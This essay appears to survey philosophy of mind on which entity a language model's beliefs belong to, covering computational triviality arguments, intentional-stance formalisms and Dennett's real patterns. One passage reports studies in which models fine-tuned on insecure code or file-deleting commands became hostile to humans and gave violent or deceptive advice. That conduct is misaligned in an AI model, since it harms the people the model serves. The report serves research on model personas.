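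Congdon objects that a user can interrupt the psychology while the thread continues. If the user tells the model to play a villain, the quasi-beliefs invert at once, but the conversation history passes along as before. This is a problem for Chalmers, who wanted his believer to be coherent as well as lasting. He can reply that people also change their minds, or that the thread is only pretending to be a villain, but then he needs a way to tell pretence from a change of belief, and the successor relation does not provide one.

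Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance because of what happens inside the network. As a model processes each token, it stores vectors that later steps use, and these can carry more than the words themselves. When researchers at Anthropic asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before the new line began and guided the words that led up to it. If the service switched models partway through that line, after "His hunger", the new model could not use the old model's vectors. It would reread the text, compute its own, and might well steer towards "habit" instead. The conversation would continue without the original intention, so Beckmann and Butlin count two successive minds where Chalmers counts one.

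### Birch's objection and the reply from Keeling and Street

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) responds to a 2025 manuscript by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who denies that any minded character lasts through a conversation. Birch points out that data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may each process one of three consecutive steps, with only a written record connecting them. He compares this record to the notes a doctor leaves for a patient's next doctor, which don't make the two doctors one person. Birch allows that single steps might involve momentary mental states, but he thinks that users project the lasting companion onto the conversation, much as people see intentions in a film of moving triangles.

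Birch's argument doesn't distinguish the transcript from what a model can recover from it. As Kocakir and Ugurdag stress, the stored vectors depend only on the text and the weights, so Birch is right that a second copy of the model could use the text to recompute everything one step passes on. But that doesn't make the connection thin. When a second server running the same model rereads the poem, it recreates nearly the same vectors, including the plan to end on "rabbit", which the text so far never mentions. A number that the model picked at random and never wrote down would be lost. Keeling and Street make a similar point about the doctors. They compare two servers running one model to a doctor and an exact duplicate with the same memories and dispositions, a case where it is much less obvious that continuity fails.

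This reply doesn't cover a switch between different models, so Keeling and Street also offer one that does. They think Birch looks for the character in the wrong place, because it exists in the exchange between user and model. On their view, it has beliefs if ascribing beliefs to it is the most efficient way to predict how the exchange will go. They argue only that characters have minds if this interpretationist view of the mind is correct, and do not try to prove the view itself. The dispute is then largely about what has to continue for a character to persist. Birch requires the right connections in the machinery, whereas Keeling and Street require that the character's later beliefs build on its earlier ones, whatever produces them. In *The Princess Bride*, for example, several men in turn play the Dread Pirate Roberts, and the pirate continues as long as each of them can play him.

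They argue that their view does not give minds to characters in just any game. In their Dungeons & Dragons example, Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict what the Queen will do from her dislike of bards, but he can predict it equally well by thinking about Roberta and how she imagines the Queen. Thinking about Roberta also prepares him for when she breaks character. Attributing minds only to the two players explains the game at least as well as attributing minds to their characters too, so on this view the Queen and the bard have no minds of their own.

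A chatbot's character would lack a mind for the same reason if someone stood behind it as Roberta stands behind the Queen. Keeling and Street consider whether the model could be that someone and conclude that it is not. They note that many instances or models may produce a single character, but this argument fits poorly with their own view that spreading the work over many machines doesn't prevent a character from having a mind. Their better argument is that outside dialogues, trained models often produce output that makes no sense as the behaviour of any person, so there is little sign of a stable psychology behind the assistant.

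The mind might also exist only in the user's imagination. In the film *Cast Away*, Chuck talks to a volleyball named Wilson. Keeling and Street imagine that Chuck has a brother, Schmuck, and that each man independently predicts what Wilson will do from its supposed beliefs and desires. Nothing about the ball would lead them to the same theory. By contrast, two users who predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request can find out who was right. This shows that the chatbot's behaviour has a pattern that doesn't depend on any one user's imagination, but not yet that the pattern is psychological, because people can also test their predictions about a thermostat. Keeling and Street admit that a design-stance explanation may do just as well for a model that has merely been told to be a pirate. Their case is more plausible for a long conversation in which, for example, the user scolds a character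 for condescension and it then apologises whenever it slips again.

### Which believer stays consistent?

The candidates lead to different expectations about when a language model's statements should agree with one another.

| Candidate believer | Within one conversation | Across conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token predictor | Its beliefs concern the text, so the speaker may contradict itself wherever the text makes that likely | The same text leads to the same prediction |
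| Trained model | The same beliefs about the world, whatever part the prompt sets up | The same beliefs in every conversation |
| Character | Stable until another character takes over | Stable wherever the same character returns |
| Conversation thread | Stable to the end, even if the service switches models | Free to differ from one conversation to the next |

In Baldelli and colleagues' guessing games, every branch of a conversation inherited the same history, so anything the thread already believed about its secret should have shown up in all of them. Without a private memory, it usually didn't. This is evidence against ascribing to a thread every belief its speaker claims to have, but not against ascribing beliefs that the text preserves, such as those about what the user said earlier.

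Experiments on personality are relevant to treating the trained model or the character as a believer. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. The resulting model expressed hostility to humans and gave violent or deceptive advice when asked about other subjects, while models trained on secure code did not. In a related experiment, Dunefsky and Cohan trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and it then proposed Hitler as a dinner guest. The same malicious character appeared in unrelated conversations, which the thread view gives no reason to expect.

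Someone who ascribes beliefs to the trained model could reply that the extra training produced a new model with new beliefs, but other experiments make this reply harder to defend. Two groups of researchers found directions in a network's activations that correspond to such traits. Pushing the activations along the malicious direction produced malicious answers, and pushing them the opposite way suppressed those answers, all without changing the weights. If one set of weights can produce both speakers, the weights alone do not determine what the speaker believes. There is some evidence that the change affects more than style, since the internal signals that probes classify as "true" or "false" also shift with the character the model is playing.

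Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates to the list. One ties the believer to a persona within a single conversation, and the other to a persona of the model wherever it appears. They define a persona as a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that researchers can identify again, and they doubt that every role a model can play qualifies. The default assistant qualifies, and apparently so does the malicious character. In a 2026 study they discuss, Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions in 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In one model, four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the roles, although its activations have thousands of dimensions. In all three, the main direction ran from roles close to the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to fantastical ones such as ghost and demon.

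Lu and colleagues also found that a model can drift away from the assistant character over a conversation. Keeling and Street compare gradual drift to a child growing up, and count it as one character changing its beliefs. When a user's prompt overcomes the model's training and the speaker changes abruptly, they think a new character may have replaced the old one. An interpreter who finds that early and late statements in a transcript contradict each other therefore has to decide whether one character changed its mind or two characters disagreed, and the transcript may not show which.

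## Why many interpretations fit the same system

After deciding which system is the believer and at which level to describe it, an interpreter still has to choose among many interpretations. Even saying which program a machine is running takes interpretation, because someone has to match the machine's physical states to the program's states. Engineers fix this match when they build a computer, so it is easy to overlook. The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, soon afterwards, argued that the states can generally be matched in any way, and that almost any object therefore runs almost any program. If running a program is enough to have certain beliefs, the object has those beliefs too.

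### A rock from 12:00 to 12:07

Putnam's argument is about finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. His example alternates between two states, A and B, so in seven one-minute steps it goes through ABABABA. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains Putnam's construction using a rock. Outside radiation and gravity keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let *s*1 be the set of states it passes through in the first minute, *s*2 the set for the next minute, and so on up to *s*7. Let "A" mean that the rock is in *s*1, *s*3, *s*5 or *s*7, and "B" that it is in *s*2, *s*4 or *s*6. Under these definitions, the rock goes through ABABABA. Grouping the sets differently would give the run of another automaton, and Putnam concluded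 that every ordinary object implements every automaton that takes no input.

Searle's version is less detailed. The philosopher Shagrir cites Searle's claim that the wall behind Searle implements WordStar, an early word processor. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, Searle says that everything has some description under which it behaves as if it were intelligent, and that this kind of intelligence has no psychological relevance. Searle and Putnam both wanted to show that running a program cannot be what gives anything a mind, not that walls and rocks have minds.

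Chalmers replied that whether a system implements an automaton depends on what the system would do as well as on what it does. The rock fails this test in two ways. First, if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state outside all seven sets, so its step from A to B depended on the weather. Second, most automata have states that do not come up in a given run. If the rule includes "C leads to D", some state of the rock must count as C and reliably lead to one that counts as D, but Putnam's construction assigns no state of the rock to C. Putnam had matched only the record of one run, and many different machines can produce the same record.

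Chalmers shows that this reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial. The clock goes through the same sequence of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. The interpreter matches the clock's states to the run that actually occurred when the dial is at 1, and to a run that starts from C when it is at 2. Under this interpretation, the rock would reliably make every transition that the automaton's rule requires, including those that never came up in the actual run. Objects with clocks and dials are common (marks on a rock can serve as a dial), so the problem largely remains. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because nothing that happens to them can change what they do.

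Automata with inputs are harder to match to a physical system, but a very simple device can still match a complex program. Suppose a device prints 0 whatever number it is given, while a program works out at length whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the device also has a dial and a tape that records every input, an interpreter can match each record to the state the program would have reached after those inputs. The match also holds for inputs the device could have received but didn't, so the device implements the primality tester. Anyone who ascribes beliefs about primes to the tester's inner workings would have to ascribe them to the device as well, although it never divides one number by another. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but accepts that it follows.

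He solves this by requiring more structure. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of components, and an implementation needs a separate physical region for each component. The primality tester has a current divisor, a remainder and perhaps a counter. An implementation must hold the divisor in one region and the remainder in another, and a change in the first must cause the right change in the second. A tape of past inputs has no such regions, so it doesn't implement the tester.

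In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker form of Putnam's claim, arguing that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Chalmers had already granted something close to this. Whether a trace is enough depends on what one wants to explain. Someone might doubt that a system's present experience could depend on what it would have done in circumstances that never arose. But a trace is not enough for several ways of ascribing beliefs, because they do depend on what the system would have done. Christiano's rule, for example, is that a program knows a number is prime if it would have answered differently for a composite.

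The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a stricter condition that Anderson and Piccinini proposed in 2024. On their account, the physical state in a genuine implementation must reveal exactly as much about the course of the computation as the computational state does. Suppose a rock warms through four temperatures in the morning sun, and an interpreter labels them 0, 1, 0, 1. This interpretation fails the condition because the rock's temperature reveals whether it is at the first 0 or the second, while the label 0 does not. The tape of past inputs seems to fail too, since it reveals the whole history of a run.

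Conditions like these rule out the claim that a rock runs every program, but an object may still satisfy them for more than one program. Shagrir argues that even on Chalmers's account, a single system can implement several automata at once. Someone interpreting an ordinary computer can usually ignore this, because its makers have said which program it runs. But people who agree about every step of that program can still disagree about what it believes.

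### A task for every thermostat

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, try to specify when a theorist may treat a system as if it were an agent. They assume that the theorist knows the system's policy, meaning what it would do, or with what probability, after any history of inputs. Further observation therefore could not help, and the theorist's remaining task is to find a problem that the policy solves optimally.

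A teleo-environment is an imaginary environment that receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it may also give a success signal, which the system cannot see. The ascribed goal is to make success occur at least once, and a policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher probability of that. Any teleo-environment for which the system's policy is optimal is a permissible ascription of both beliefs and a goal, since the system acts as though it were in that environment and wanted that success. The teleo-environment doesn't have to resemble the system's real surroundings.

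We can put McCarthy's view of the thermostat in this form. A room warms up while the heat is on, and an inspector arrives without warning and records a success if the temperature is OK. If no other rule for switching the heat does better in that room than the thermostat's, we may interpret the thermostat as believing that it is in such a room and wanting the temperature to be OK.

However, a theorist can construct a suitable environment for any deterministic policy, meaning one that never acts at random. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), a companion paper with the proofs, gives the construction. The environment sends readings at random. As long as the system does exactly what its policy prescribes, it has a 3/4 chance of success at every step. Once it does anything else, success never occurs again.

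The original policy eventually succeeds with probability 1, because the chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1/4)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero. Any other policy has some chance of acting differently after some possible sequence of readings. It could reach that point before succeeding, and if it then takes the wrong action, it will never succeed. Its probability of success is therefore below 1, so the original policy is the only optimal one.

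Under this construction, the thermostat believes that its readings are random, that switching on the heat has no effect on them, and that departing from its rule even once would end any hope of success. These strange beliefs explain its behavior in every possible situation just as well as the beliefs about a room that McCarthy attributes to it.

McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Every deterministic system behaves optimally for some task, so an observer cannot use this property to detect agents by their behaviour, as proposed tests for telling agents from mere devices assume. Only systems that act at random lack an environment in which their policy is the only optimal one. A random policy is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. Even these systems have permissible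 ascriptions, if only trivial ones, since any policy is optimal in an environment where the system's actions make no difference.

Permissible ascriptions can also give very different credences to the same claim. In an example from the same paper, a system either succeeds on its first step and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y. It cannot tell which environment it is in, and success requires doing A in X but B in Y. Even if it enters X 90 per cent of the time, it should do B, because in X it has already succeeded and a further success adds nothing.

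An interpreter who sees the system do B can explain this in two ways. On one interpretation, the system updates its beliefs as though it had failed, so it is certain that it is in Y and has a credence of 0 that it is in X. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, and they prove that it always leads from one permissible ascription to another. On the other interpretation, the system updates by Bayes' rule on what it has sensed and has a credence of 0.9 that it is in X, but it also believes it is in a world where success can happen only once. Both interpretations fit every action the system will ever take.

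Older theorems in decision theory show that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, one can represent them by probabilities and utilities that are unique apart from fairly simple transformations. McGregor and colleagues point out that these theorems take the agent's preferences as given, but a theorist who sees only behaviour doesn't have them. In McGregor and colleagues' own framework, the environments that fit one policy may have little in common.

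They suspect that the way to choose among ascriptions is through bounded rationality, which compares a system only with others that have the same limitations. Their example is a driver who wants to take the second exit from a motorway but has no memory and cannot tell the exits apart. A driver who always turns off will take the first exit, and one who never turns off will miss the second. The best policy is to turn off with probability 1/2 at each exit, which succeeds one time in four. This random policy is uniquely optimal among drivers without memory, so limits on memory can change which systems are optimal for a task. But the beliefs this interpretation ascribes no longer update consistently as the driver passes the exits.

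### Three readings of a coin counter

The environments made to fit a policy give no information about what happens inside the system. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, require the ascribed beliefs to change correctly from one internal state to the next. Their interpretations consist of a model that gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis about the world, and a map that assigns a probability distribution over those hypotheses to each internal state of the system.

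Suppose the machine is in state *y*, receives input *s*, and moves to state *y*′. In the simplest case, where the hypotheses concern something that doesn't change over time, the interpretation is consistent if, for every hypothesis *h*,

*P*(*h* in state *y*) × *P*(*s* given *h*) = *P*(*s* in state *y*) × *P*(*h* in state *y*′).

The belief assigned to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives when the old belief is updated on *s*. Whether an interpretation meets this condition is a definite mathematical question about the machine. The answer doesn't depend on the real environment, because Virgo and colleagues wanted to allow for reasoners whose beliefs are consistent but wrong.

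The requirement does exclude some interpretations. Consider a machine with finitely many states in which any input might take it from any state to any other. Its new state gives no reliable information about the input it has just received, and Virgo and colleagues show that every state must then carry the same beliefs. But if a machine receives an input it had believed impossible, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what it should believe next, and the definition allows any belief.

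A machine that counts a coin's heads (*h*) and tails (*t*) passes easily. Virgo and colleagues interpret a machine like this as estimating the coin's bias, *p*, which is its probability of landing heads. They use a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), whose density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1) and whose mean is *a*/(*a*+*b*). When the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by *p*, which turns Beta(*a*, *b*) into Beta(*a*+1, *b*). When it lands tails, the rule multiplies the density by 1−*p*, which adds one to *b*. A machine that adds one to the right count therefore updates correctly, whatever the starting values of *a* and *b*.

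An interpreter can thus read the state as Beta(1+*h*, 1+*t*) or as Beta(5+*h*, 5+*t*). On the uniform reading, the machine starts from Beta(1, 1) and considers every bias equally likely. On the cautious reading, it starts from Beta(5, 5) and expects a roughly fair coin, as though it had already seen four heads and four tails. Virgo and colleagues also interpret a machine that stores only the difference between its two counts as believing that the coin is one of two kinds, one landing heads 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. This two-coin reading can also fit a machine that stores both counts, because the counts determine their difference.

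| Reading of the counter | Belief before any tosses | Expected chance of heads after three heads and one tail |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every bias is equally likely | 4/6 ≈ 0.667 |
| Cautious | The coin is probably close to fair | 8/14 ≈ 0.571 |
| Two-coin | The bias is 0.75 or 0.25, with equal credence | 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7 |

In the two-coin case, each head triples the odds that the coin is the heads-biased one, and each tail divides them by three. After three heads and one tail, the odds are nine to one, which gives the credence of 0.9.

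More tosses bring the uniform and cautious readings closer together. After 300 heads and 100 tails, they give expectations of 0.749 and 0.744. But no number of further tosses can show which reading was right after the first four. The two-coin reading can remain far from both even when it gives the same forecast. After 50 heads and 50 tails, all three give an even chance of heads on the next toss, but the machine is confident that the coin is close to fair on the uniform reading, while on the two-coin reading it is certain that the coin is biased and has no idea which way.

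Nothing in the counter's mechanism favours one of these readings. All three describe the same states and transitions, so they do not differ in their level of description. Virgo and colleagues leave open that the wider context might help decide between them, for example if an engineer designed the device with one interpretation in mind. The counter's output might also help. Suppose a screen connected to the counter displays 0.667 after three heads and one tail. This seems to support the uniform reading, but a defender of the cautious reading can say that the machine believes 0.571 and displays a higher number.

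### A chess program that wants to lose

That defence explains behaviour by a belief combined with a flaw in how the machine acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined how far such explanations can go when applied to people. An AI system meant to serve someone's preferences might try to infer them from that person's behaviour. But people are systematically irrational, so the system has to work out their goals and their irrationality at the same time.

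In this model, a reward function *R* gives a number for each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. A planner *p* takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, bias and confusion. The pair explains the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Even someone who knows π perfectly cannot rule out any reward function, because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. If the agent's real goal could be anything, then for any action an assistant takes on the agent's behalf, there is a possible goal that makes the action at least half as bad as the worst thing the assistant could have done.

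Preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a goal and a planner, by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they describe three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be. For a chess program, the first pair is no goal and a planner that produces the program's moves regardless. The second is the goal of making exactly the move the program makes in each position, and a planner that picks whatever is most rewarding immediately. The third is the goal of avoiding exactly those moves, and a planner that always picks the least rewarding option.

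Describing each of these pairs takes little more information than describing the policy. No other pair that explains the policy can take much less, because applying its planner to its reward function reproduces the policy. This is true even if the sensible explanation is very short. If "wants to win and searches six moves ahead" determines every move, that phrase is also a description of the policy, so it can be used in the absurd pairs.

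Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image that fits the same behavior. If the sensible explanation is that the program is a capable player that wants to win, the mirror image is that it wants to lose but, through a consistent error, plays to win. The mirror image reverses the reward and uses a planner that acts as the original planner would for the opposite of whatever reward it receives. This adds only two minus signs to the sensible explanation, so a preference for simplicity hardly helps us choose between them.

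The proof assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but in a language designed for the purpose, the sensible pair could be the shortest. The proof also treats pairs as equally simple if they differ in complexity by no more than a fixed amount, so the sensible pair might still be slightly simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the absurd ones, but they present this as a conjecture. Their evidence includes the amount of detail such an account would need. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include that difference.

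People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these "normative assumptions" from behaviour alone.

Their theorems are about goals, but the argument also applies to beliefs. If a planner takes a set of beliefs as well as a reward function but ignores both, its behavior is compatible with any beliefs. Reversing both the beliefs and the way the planner acts on them also leaves its behavior unchanged. For example, a thermostat could believe that the room is too hot whenever it is too cold, want the temperature to be OK, and always act on the opposite of what it believes. An interpreter who assumes the thermostat is rational can reject this interpretation, but not the one on which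 it believes its readings are random, because there it acts perfectly rationally on its beliefs.

### A waterfall that plays chess

The main restriction people have proposed is that an interpretation must not do the hard part of the computation itself. Christiano states this informally in *Towards formalizing universality*. Aaronson offers a more exact version, using an example in the style of Putnam and Searle.

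A waterfall takes each initial state of the water to some final state. If we label each initial state with a chess position, and the final state it leads to with a good move in that position, then under these labels the waterfall plays chess. Aaronson asks what would happen if someone tried to use it. The player would need an efficient procedure for turning a chess position into an initial state of the water, and another for turning the final state into a move. Computer scientists call this a reduction of one problem to another. But to write the labels, somebody must already have worked out the good moves. Aaronson therefore conjectures that for any chess-playing algorithm that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't, and that needs similar time and memory.

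If the conjecture is true, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, and this doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. A person using a real chess computer also has to translate positions into its input format and its output into moves, but these translations are easy and wouldn't help find a move without the computer. The conjecture is unproven, and it assumes a reasonable way of writing down the states of the water, since one could choose a notation that already contained the answers to chess problems. Aaronson replies that every computational problem depends on a choice of notation. Factoring would be trivial if people always wrote numbers as products of primes, but nobody would consider that a solution.

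Complexity theorists have met the same difficulty. They wanted to identify the hardest of the problems that computers can solve efficiently, meaning those to which every other such problem reduces. If the reduction may use any efficient algorithm, every problem qualifies, because the reduction can solve the original problem and ignore the other one. So they allow only weaker reductions, such as those with too little working memory to store the whole input. Aaronson draws a general rule from this, that calling one process equivalent to another means something only if a translator too weak to solve either problem could show that it is.

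According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland objected in 1996 that Putnam chooses the computation first and then groups the rock's states to fit it. Copeland wanted the interpreter to fix the mapping before the computation runs and not change it along the way. Someone who fixed the meanings of A and B at 12:03 could not tell from the rock what comes at 12:05. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* gives a simpler example of the triviality. By Putnam's method, a list of consecutive integers implements any machine, with the integer *N* standing for the machine's *N*th step, but this mapping only lists the steps of a computation that someone has already carried out.

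The restriction also rules out interpreting the device that prints zeros and records its inputs as a primality tester. To find out which state of the tester corresponds to a given record, the interpreter has to run the tester. All the arithmetic takes place in the mapping, so it can't be attributed to the device.

The restriction has much less effect on the other rival interpretations, because they require so little computation. The uniform and cautious readings of the coin counter differ only in whether the interpreter adds one or five to each count. The mirror-image chess program needs a few reversed signs. Interpreting the thermostat as believing that its readings are random requires only a copy of the thermostat's own rule, which takes no work to make. None of these interpretations brings in the results of a computation that the system did not perform. The restriction prevents an interpreter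 from crediting a system with too much, but it gives no way to choose between two easy translations that contradict each other.

It is also unclear how much work an interpreter can do before a belief no longer counts as the program's. In Christiano's example of a program that simulates Alice and Bob atom by atom, an interpreter may need a great deal of computation to find Bob among the atoms. A limit as strict as those in complexity theory might therefore exclude the program's beliefs about him. Aaronson's thought experiment suggests a better test, which is to take the program away and see what the interpreter can still do. Without the simulation, an interpreter with even the best method for recognising people among atoms could not work out where Bob will be at 9:20, so that belief can be credited to the program. Many cases will be less clear. For example, an interpreter who knows that people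 usually put keys in their pockets could guess where the key is without any simulation, and would then have to decide how much of the answer to credit to the program.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework establishes which ascriptions are consistent with a policy, but not which are more natural or useful. Dennett's point, however, was that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than others. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would ever help to explain a real agent's behavior by saying that the agent believes it must act exactly as it does. A theorist must already know what the thermostat will do in every situation to describe the imaginary environment in which its readings are random, so the beliefs ascribed this way cannot help anyone predict what it will do next.

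## Predictive success as a way to choose between interpretations

An interpretation can fit a system's behaviour without helping anyone to predict it, as the imaginary environments of McGregor and colleagues do. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives a simpler example, the lectern in Dennett's lecture room. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But everyone already knew that the lectern would not move, and Dennett chose the belief and desire to match.

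Dennett asked that an interpretation yield predictions that people could not have made without it. On his criterion, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously", and it believes a proposition if the most predictive interpretation of the system includes that belief. He meant this as an account of what having a belief is, for people as well as machines.

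An interpretation can fail a test only if the beliefs it ascribes are fixed before the behaviour occurs. Dennett's rule is to ascribe the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have in its situation. For example, someone who watched another person load a gun ought to believe that the gun is loaded, and people need a very good explanation before they will accept that the observer doesn't believe it. The basic desires include survival, food and comfort.

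The predictions need not be exact. A chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, so an opponent who assumes the player wants to win can ignore most of them. Nobody can predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, but an observer may be confident that the trader will not buy utilities today.

### What the Martians would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection to this criterion. Suppose Martians understand people as easily as engineers understand thermostats. They can predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance by tracking subatomic particles, without needing to ascribe beliefs to anyone. If having beliefs depends on being worth treating as a believer, it seems that people have beliefs from one another's point of view but not from the Martians'.

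Dennett replied that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work for them is an objective fact. In his example, Martians can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. He could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who do not see what those movements have in common have missed a real pattern.

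In Dennett's story, a Martian then enters a predicting contest with a human. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She repeats that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's correct prediction looks like magic to the Martian, because the human knows nothing about the junction.

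Dennett himself pointed out a flaw in the story, which is that the Martian, by betting against the human, already treats one human as having beliefs. He suggested that the human might disguise himself as a Martian, and added that Martians who observe, predict and communicate must at least see themselves as believers. A member of his audience objected that the Martian could use physics to predict the human's prediction too. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still not understand how a mechanism with so little information had produced a true sentence.

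A patient Martian could find the pattern by simulating many variations of the telephone call and noticing that most of them end with a car on the drive. The Martians already have every fact about what will happen, but they lack a generalisation that covers all those cases at once. Dennett needs a reason to call such a generalisation real.

### How many bits a pattern saves

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gave that reason in terms of data compression. He printed six frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program made them all. It printed ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, to form five vertical black bars, and then added random noise in varying amounts. Frames A and C had 25 per cent noise, in different places. D had almost none, and F had so much that nobody could see the bars.

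Sending someone a frame takes 900 bits at one bit per dot. Frame D can be described much more briefly as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, with a few listed exceptions. Dennett borrowed the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone finds that description.

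Noise makes the list of exceptions longer. If a fraction *e* of the predictions fail at random, the best code for recording which ones failed takes on average

*H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

bits per prediction. This quantity is the entropy of the error rate. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, *H* is 0.81, so the exceptions take about 730 bits and the bar-code description is still worth having. If half are wrong, *H* is 1 and the exceptions take all 900 bits. That is why Dennett said that describing F as a bar code would on average take slightly longer than listing its dots.

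A letter is enough to identify one of these six frames only if the receiver already has them. Dennett argued that a general system would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and those names would themselves be 900 bits long.

### A chess player made of cells

Dennett then applied the idea to a world in which everyone can see all the physics. The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, takes place on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it is on at the next tick; otherwise it is off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole future of the grid without error.

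Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that re-forms one cell further along a diagonal every four ticks, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks. People who talk about gliders and eaters have moved from the physical stance to the design stance, and their predictions can fail because stray debris can break either object. In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer from enough of these parts. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10 trillion cells and a screen 3 kilometres across to display it.

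Suppose such a machine is playing chess against itself. One way to predict what it will do is to work out the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Another is to learn which groups of cells stand for which chess moves, find White's best move, and predict the stream of gliders that stands for it. The second prediction may fail if the program plays badly or debris damages the machine. Dennett thought the saving in effort was easily worth the risk. He also thought it was no greater than the saving people make when they predict that someone will duck to avoid a brick.

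The physics here is complete, simple and never wrong, so the chess description can't be useful only because the underlying laws are unknown. But the example also shows that Dennett was counting two different things. With the bar codes, he counted the length of a description. The rule of Life is very short, and someone who already has a record of the grid needs nothing else to predict how it will change, so the chess description mainly saves that person computing time.

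### Two interpreters with different errors

Two people can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones sees a bar code with a lot of noise. Brown has noticed some regularity in what Jones calls noise, and uses a more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones answers that Brown has to work very hard for each prediction, while Jones can make more bets with the simpler pattern and is getting just as rich. Dennett counts both patterns as real because both interpreters do better than chance once they allow for their errors.

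A calculation shows when the extra detail is worth having. It uses a standard rule, the minimum description length principle, which *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) states as choosing the explanation with the smallest sum of two lengths: the length of the explanation, and the length of whatever data it leaves unexplained. For an interpretation that takes *L* bits to state and has error rate *e*, the total cost over *n* predictions is

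*L* + *n* × *H*(*e*).

Suppose two people interpret a chess program. Interpretation A is that the program wants to win and holds a list of particular opinions, such as that knights are worth more than bishops. It takes 200 bits to state and mispredicts 5 per cent of moves. Interpretation B is that the program wants to win and thinks only about the next few moves. It takes 60 bits and mispredicts 10 per cent. The binary entropies of these error rates are about 0.286 and 0.469 bits per move.

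| Number of moves | Cost of interpretation A (bits) | Cost of interpretation B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 + 143 = 343 | 60 + 234 = 294 |
| 767 | 200 + 220 = 420 | 60 + 360 = 420 |
| 1,000 | 200 + 286 = 486 | 60 + 469 = 529 |

Interpretation A takes 140 more bits to state but saves about 0.183 bits on each move, so it gives the shorter total description after about 767 moves. Someone who has to account for 500 moves should therefore say that the program has no particular opinion about knights, but should say that it has one if they have to account for 1,000, even though the program hasn't changed.

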